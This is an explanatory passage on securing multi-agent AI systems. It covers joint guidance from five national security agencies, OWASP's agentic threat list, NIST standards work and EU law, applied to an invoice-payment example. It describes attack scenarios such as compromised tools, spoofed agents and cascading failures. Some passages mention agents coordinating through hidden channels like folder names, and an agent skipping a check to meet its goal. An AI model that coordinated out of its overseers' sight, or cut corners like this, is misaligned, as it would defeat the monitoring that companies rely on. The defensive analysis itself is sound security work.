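Security agencies advise companies to keep agents away from high-risk work and to make sure they can contain and undo what agents do. Following this advice is voluntary for most companies.

The most detailed official document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and they published it on 1 May. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), describes it as the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI.

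The agencies' guidance is not law. It describes what organisations "should" do, and its disclaimer states that the material is general and isn't legal advice.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. The examples in the last column apply them to the invoice system.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone impersonates it | The payment agent can pay any account, not only those of known suppliers |
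| Design and configuration | The company sets the system up insecurely | The software checks the orchestrator's rights once, at start-up, and never again |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to clear all invoices by morning skips the account check |
| Structural | Connections between agents, tools and the outside world spread errors and attacks | A false account number reaches the case file and the supplier database |
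| Accountability | Nobody can work out why the system acted | The logs show the transfer but not where the account number came from |

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice system. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts, and other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies don't report how often such attacks happen.

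The agencies' general advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. By that standard, the manufacturer shouldn't let its agents pay suppliers overnight with nobody watching. The agents could instead prepare the payments for an employee to release in the morning. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping processes of little value.

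### What the agencies advise about connected agents

The scenario for structural risks begins with a small flaw in the orchestration, not an attack. The flaw makes agents replan and hand unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of computing resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. One agent selects a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise another agent, and the attack spreads because the agents trust each other's messages.

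Several of the recommendations deal directly with interactions:

- Authenticate both sides of every call between agents.
- Keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it.
- Record all exchanges between agents in a unified audit log, and don't let agents write to the logs.
- Set an expiry time on delegated permissions and record who granted them.
- Require approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high.

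A register and an audit log wouldn't have been enough in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI's own agents communicated through folder names. The agencies do mention hidden channels as a risk and recommend monitoring agents' internal processes as well as their inputs and outputs.

When several agents approve an action, the guidance doesn't require them to use different models or sources, so their agreement may add little assurance. It separately recommends checking critical outputs against multiple sources, and the manufacturer would need to combine the two recommendations.

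The agencies also recommend analysing the whole system with System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts start with a loss the company wants to avoid, then work out which actions could cause it and under what conditions. For the manufacturer, one such loss is a payment to a thief, and one dangerous action is a transfer to an account known only from an e-mail. Testing the five agents separately could miss this danger.

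### Resilience before efficiency

The agencies conclude that companies should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. For the manufacturer, resilience could mean that employees can still pay suppliers if the agents have to be switched off. The manufacturer could also hold each transfer for two days before sending it, to make payments easier to reverse. Containment would limit how much money or data one compromised agent can reach.

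These measures cost money. If Norden Tools gives a 2% discount for immediate payment, a two-day hold on a €4,800 invoice costs the manufacturer €96. The agencies ask companies to accept such costs, but they don't estimate them or rank their recommendations by how much each reduces risk. A small company therefore gets little help deciding where to start.

One of the main recommendations highlighted by CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, is to limit agents' access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems. In a follow-up on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that complex interactions between agents make visibility, accountability and oversight harder. It still encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cyber security.

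### The OWASP list

The agencies refer companies to OWASP, an open community that publishes free security guidance, among other sources, for a list of known threats. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, and this was still the edition on its website in early December 2026. Two of the ten entries deal mainly with interactions between agents.

#### Insecure communication between agents

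Entry ASI07 covers messages that an attacker can forge, change or replay. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent using a copied description. Other agents accept it and send it messages, which the attacker can then intercept or alter. This is much like the Agent Card spoofing that Li and colleagues tested.

Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work on the list, attributes the risk to missing encryption, authentication or "semantic validation" (checking the content of a message). Microsoft mentions only weak authentication and integrity checks in its one-line description of the entry. The broader definition fits the manufacturer's case better, because the mail reader's report about Norden Tools could be false even with a valid signature.

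#### Cascading failures

ASI08 covers a single fault or attack that spreads through connected agents and does more damage as it goes. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. The company's other defence agents respond to the alert by shutting down systems, so the company causes its own outage. According to SC Media, OWASP's signs of such a failure include rapid spread and spread between customers who share a service.

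Signatures wouldn't stop the false alert either, so a company needs limits on what agents can do in response to one alert.

#### How strong is the evidence behind the list?

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes its ten risks as the "lived experience" of early users. It names a specific case for six of them, but not for ASI07 or ASI08. Experiments have demonstrated both of these risks, but their place on the list isn't evidence that they happen often in companies.

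The list had reviewers from NIST (the US standards agency) and the Alan Turing Institute, but also from companies that sell cloud services or AI security. Security vendors also sponsor the wider project.

OWASP's separate guide to modelling threats in multi-agent systems has gaps as well. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) points out that it omits harm caused by monitoring itself. For example, a monitor that paraphrases messages to stop agents from coordinating secretly might lose context that the next agent needs. The guide also covers only part of the problem of goals changing unintentionally as one agent after another restates them.

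On 2 September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its better-known list for applications built on language models. The new edition draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Excessive agency, or giving a model more freedom or access than it needs, now ranks third. OWASP also received a donation of the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's advice to enforcing rules while agents are running.

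### NIST's standards work

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two programmes that work on agents. One is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST justifies the initiative partly by the risk that companies will be slow to adopt agents if they can't rely on them or connect them to other systems. The launch set no requirements for companies.

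The other, more specific programme will adapt NIST's large existing catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. NIST is preparing "overlays", each a complete set of controls for one type of system, with instructions for applying them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* includes single-agent and multi-agent systems among the planned uses.

NIST released the concept paper on 14 August 2025. It later published an annotated outline for another planned overlay, on predictive AI, and asked for comments by 13 February 2026, before the first public draft. A company cannot certify against a concept paper or outline, so it should check that an overlay is final before writing it into a contract.

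US federal agencies have to apply controls from SP 800-53 to their own systems. A finished multi-agent overlay could therefore matter sooner to them, and to contractors that run systems for them, than to the manufacturer.

### How much do the frameworks cover?

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares 16 security frameworks with a list of 193 multi-agent risks in nine categories. The paper responds to a request for information from NIST.

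To build the list, the researchers first compiled a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters. They had a generative AI model search it for threats and explain why each one differed from the known risks of single models, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the researchers revised or removed the weak ones. They then scored each framework on every item in the final list, using a three-point scale.

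The material from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative ranked first overall, with 65.3% coverage, and first for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ranked first for development and operation. The weakest categories were non-determinism, where the same input can lead to different actions, with an average score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Five of the 193 items had no coverage in any framework.

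Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any category, which seems to contradict OWASP's 65.3%. The two results are compatible if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's overall 65.3% would then be an average score of 1.96, just under the researchers' expected minimum of 2. A framework that covered nothing would still get 33% on this scale.

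Scoring frameworks against the researchers' own list has other limits. The ranking could change with a different list, and a framework loses points for leaving out a threat even if the threat is unimportant or hardly specific to multi-agent systems. For example, one item concerns attackers who hijack keyboard shortcuts to obtain an approval, which could happen just as easily with one agent.

The scores also measure what a framework covers, not whether its advice works, so a company that follows all of OWASP's advice can't assume it has removed 65.3% of its risk. The comparison is more useful for finding gaps. For example, a company that relies on one framework could check what that framework recommends about data leaks between agents.

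### Which duties are binding?

Laws that never mention agents can still apply to interactions between them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to protect personal data and to process no more of it than the purpose needs, whether a person or an agent handles it. When the orchestrator sends the payment agent a supplier contact's private phone number, the manufacturer may be breaking that rule even if nobody outside the company sees it. Many of the internal leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues counted could raise the same legal problem if they involved real people's data.

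Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer a check that the payee's name matches the account number, and to warn the payer if it doesn't. This check would probably flag the fraudulent transfer to Norden Tools if the account belonged to somebody else. But the warning may go to the payment agent at two in the morning, so the manufacturer's software has to stop the transfer whenever there is a warning. Companies can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches.

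The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Not all of these duties apply yet. Paying suppliers isn't classed as high-risk, and using five agents for it instead of one doesn't by itself change that.

### Who answers when agents of two companies interact?

An agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and responsibility falls on the companies or people behind it. How they share a loss depends on their contract and the law governing it. Governance Institute of Australia (2026) treats how far an organisation is liable for its agents as a separate legal question.

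Suppose the bank runs the payment agent, and the doctored invoice misleads the manufacturer's orchestrator into ordering the transfer. The bank can argue that it carried out a valid instruction. The manufacturer can reply that nobody at the company decided to pay the new account, and that the bank's agent ignored a recent change of bank details.

The joint guidance settles little of this dispute. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but the manufacturer's internal policy doesn't bind the bank. The two companies need a contract that covers which agents may give instructions, up to what amount, and who bears the loss if an agent is deceived. It should also set a deadline for reporting a compromised agent and require both sides to keep their logs.

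Those logs have to show who sent what. The agencies recommend mutual TLS, a protocol in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, partly so that a sender can't later deny sending a message. But mutual TLS alone doesn't produce a signed copy of the message that a company could show a court. The agencies separately recommend signing commands, and the bank and the manufacturer would need to store the signed instructions.
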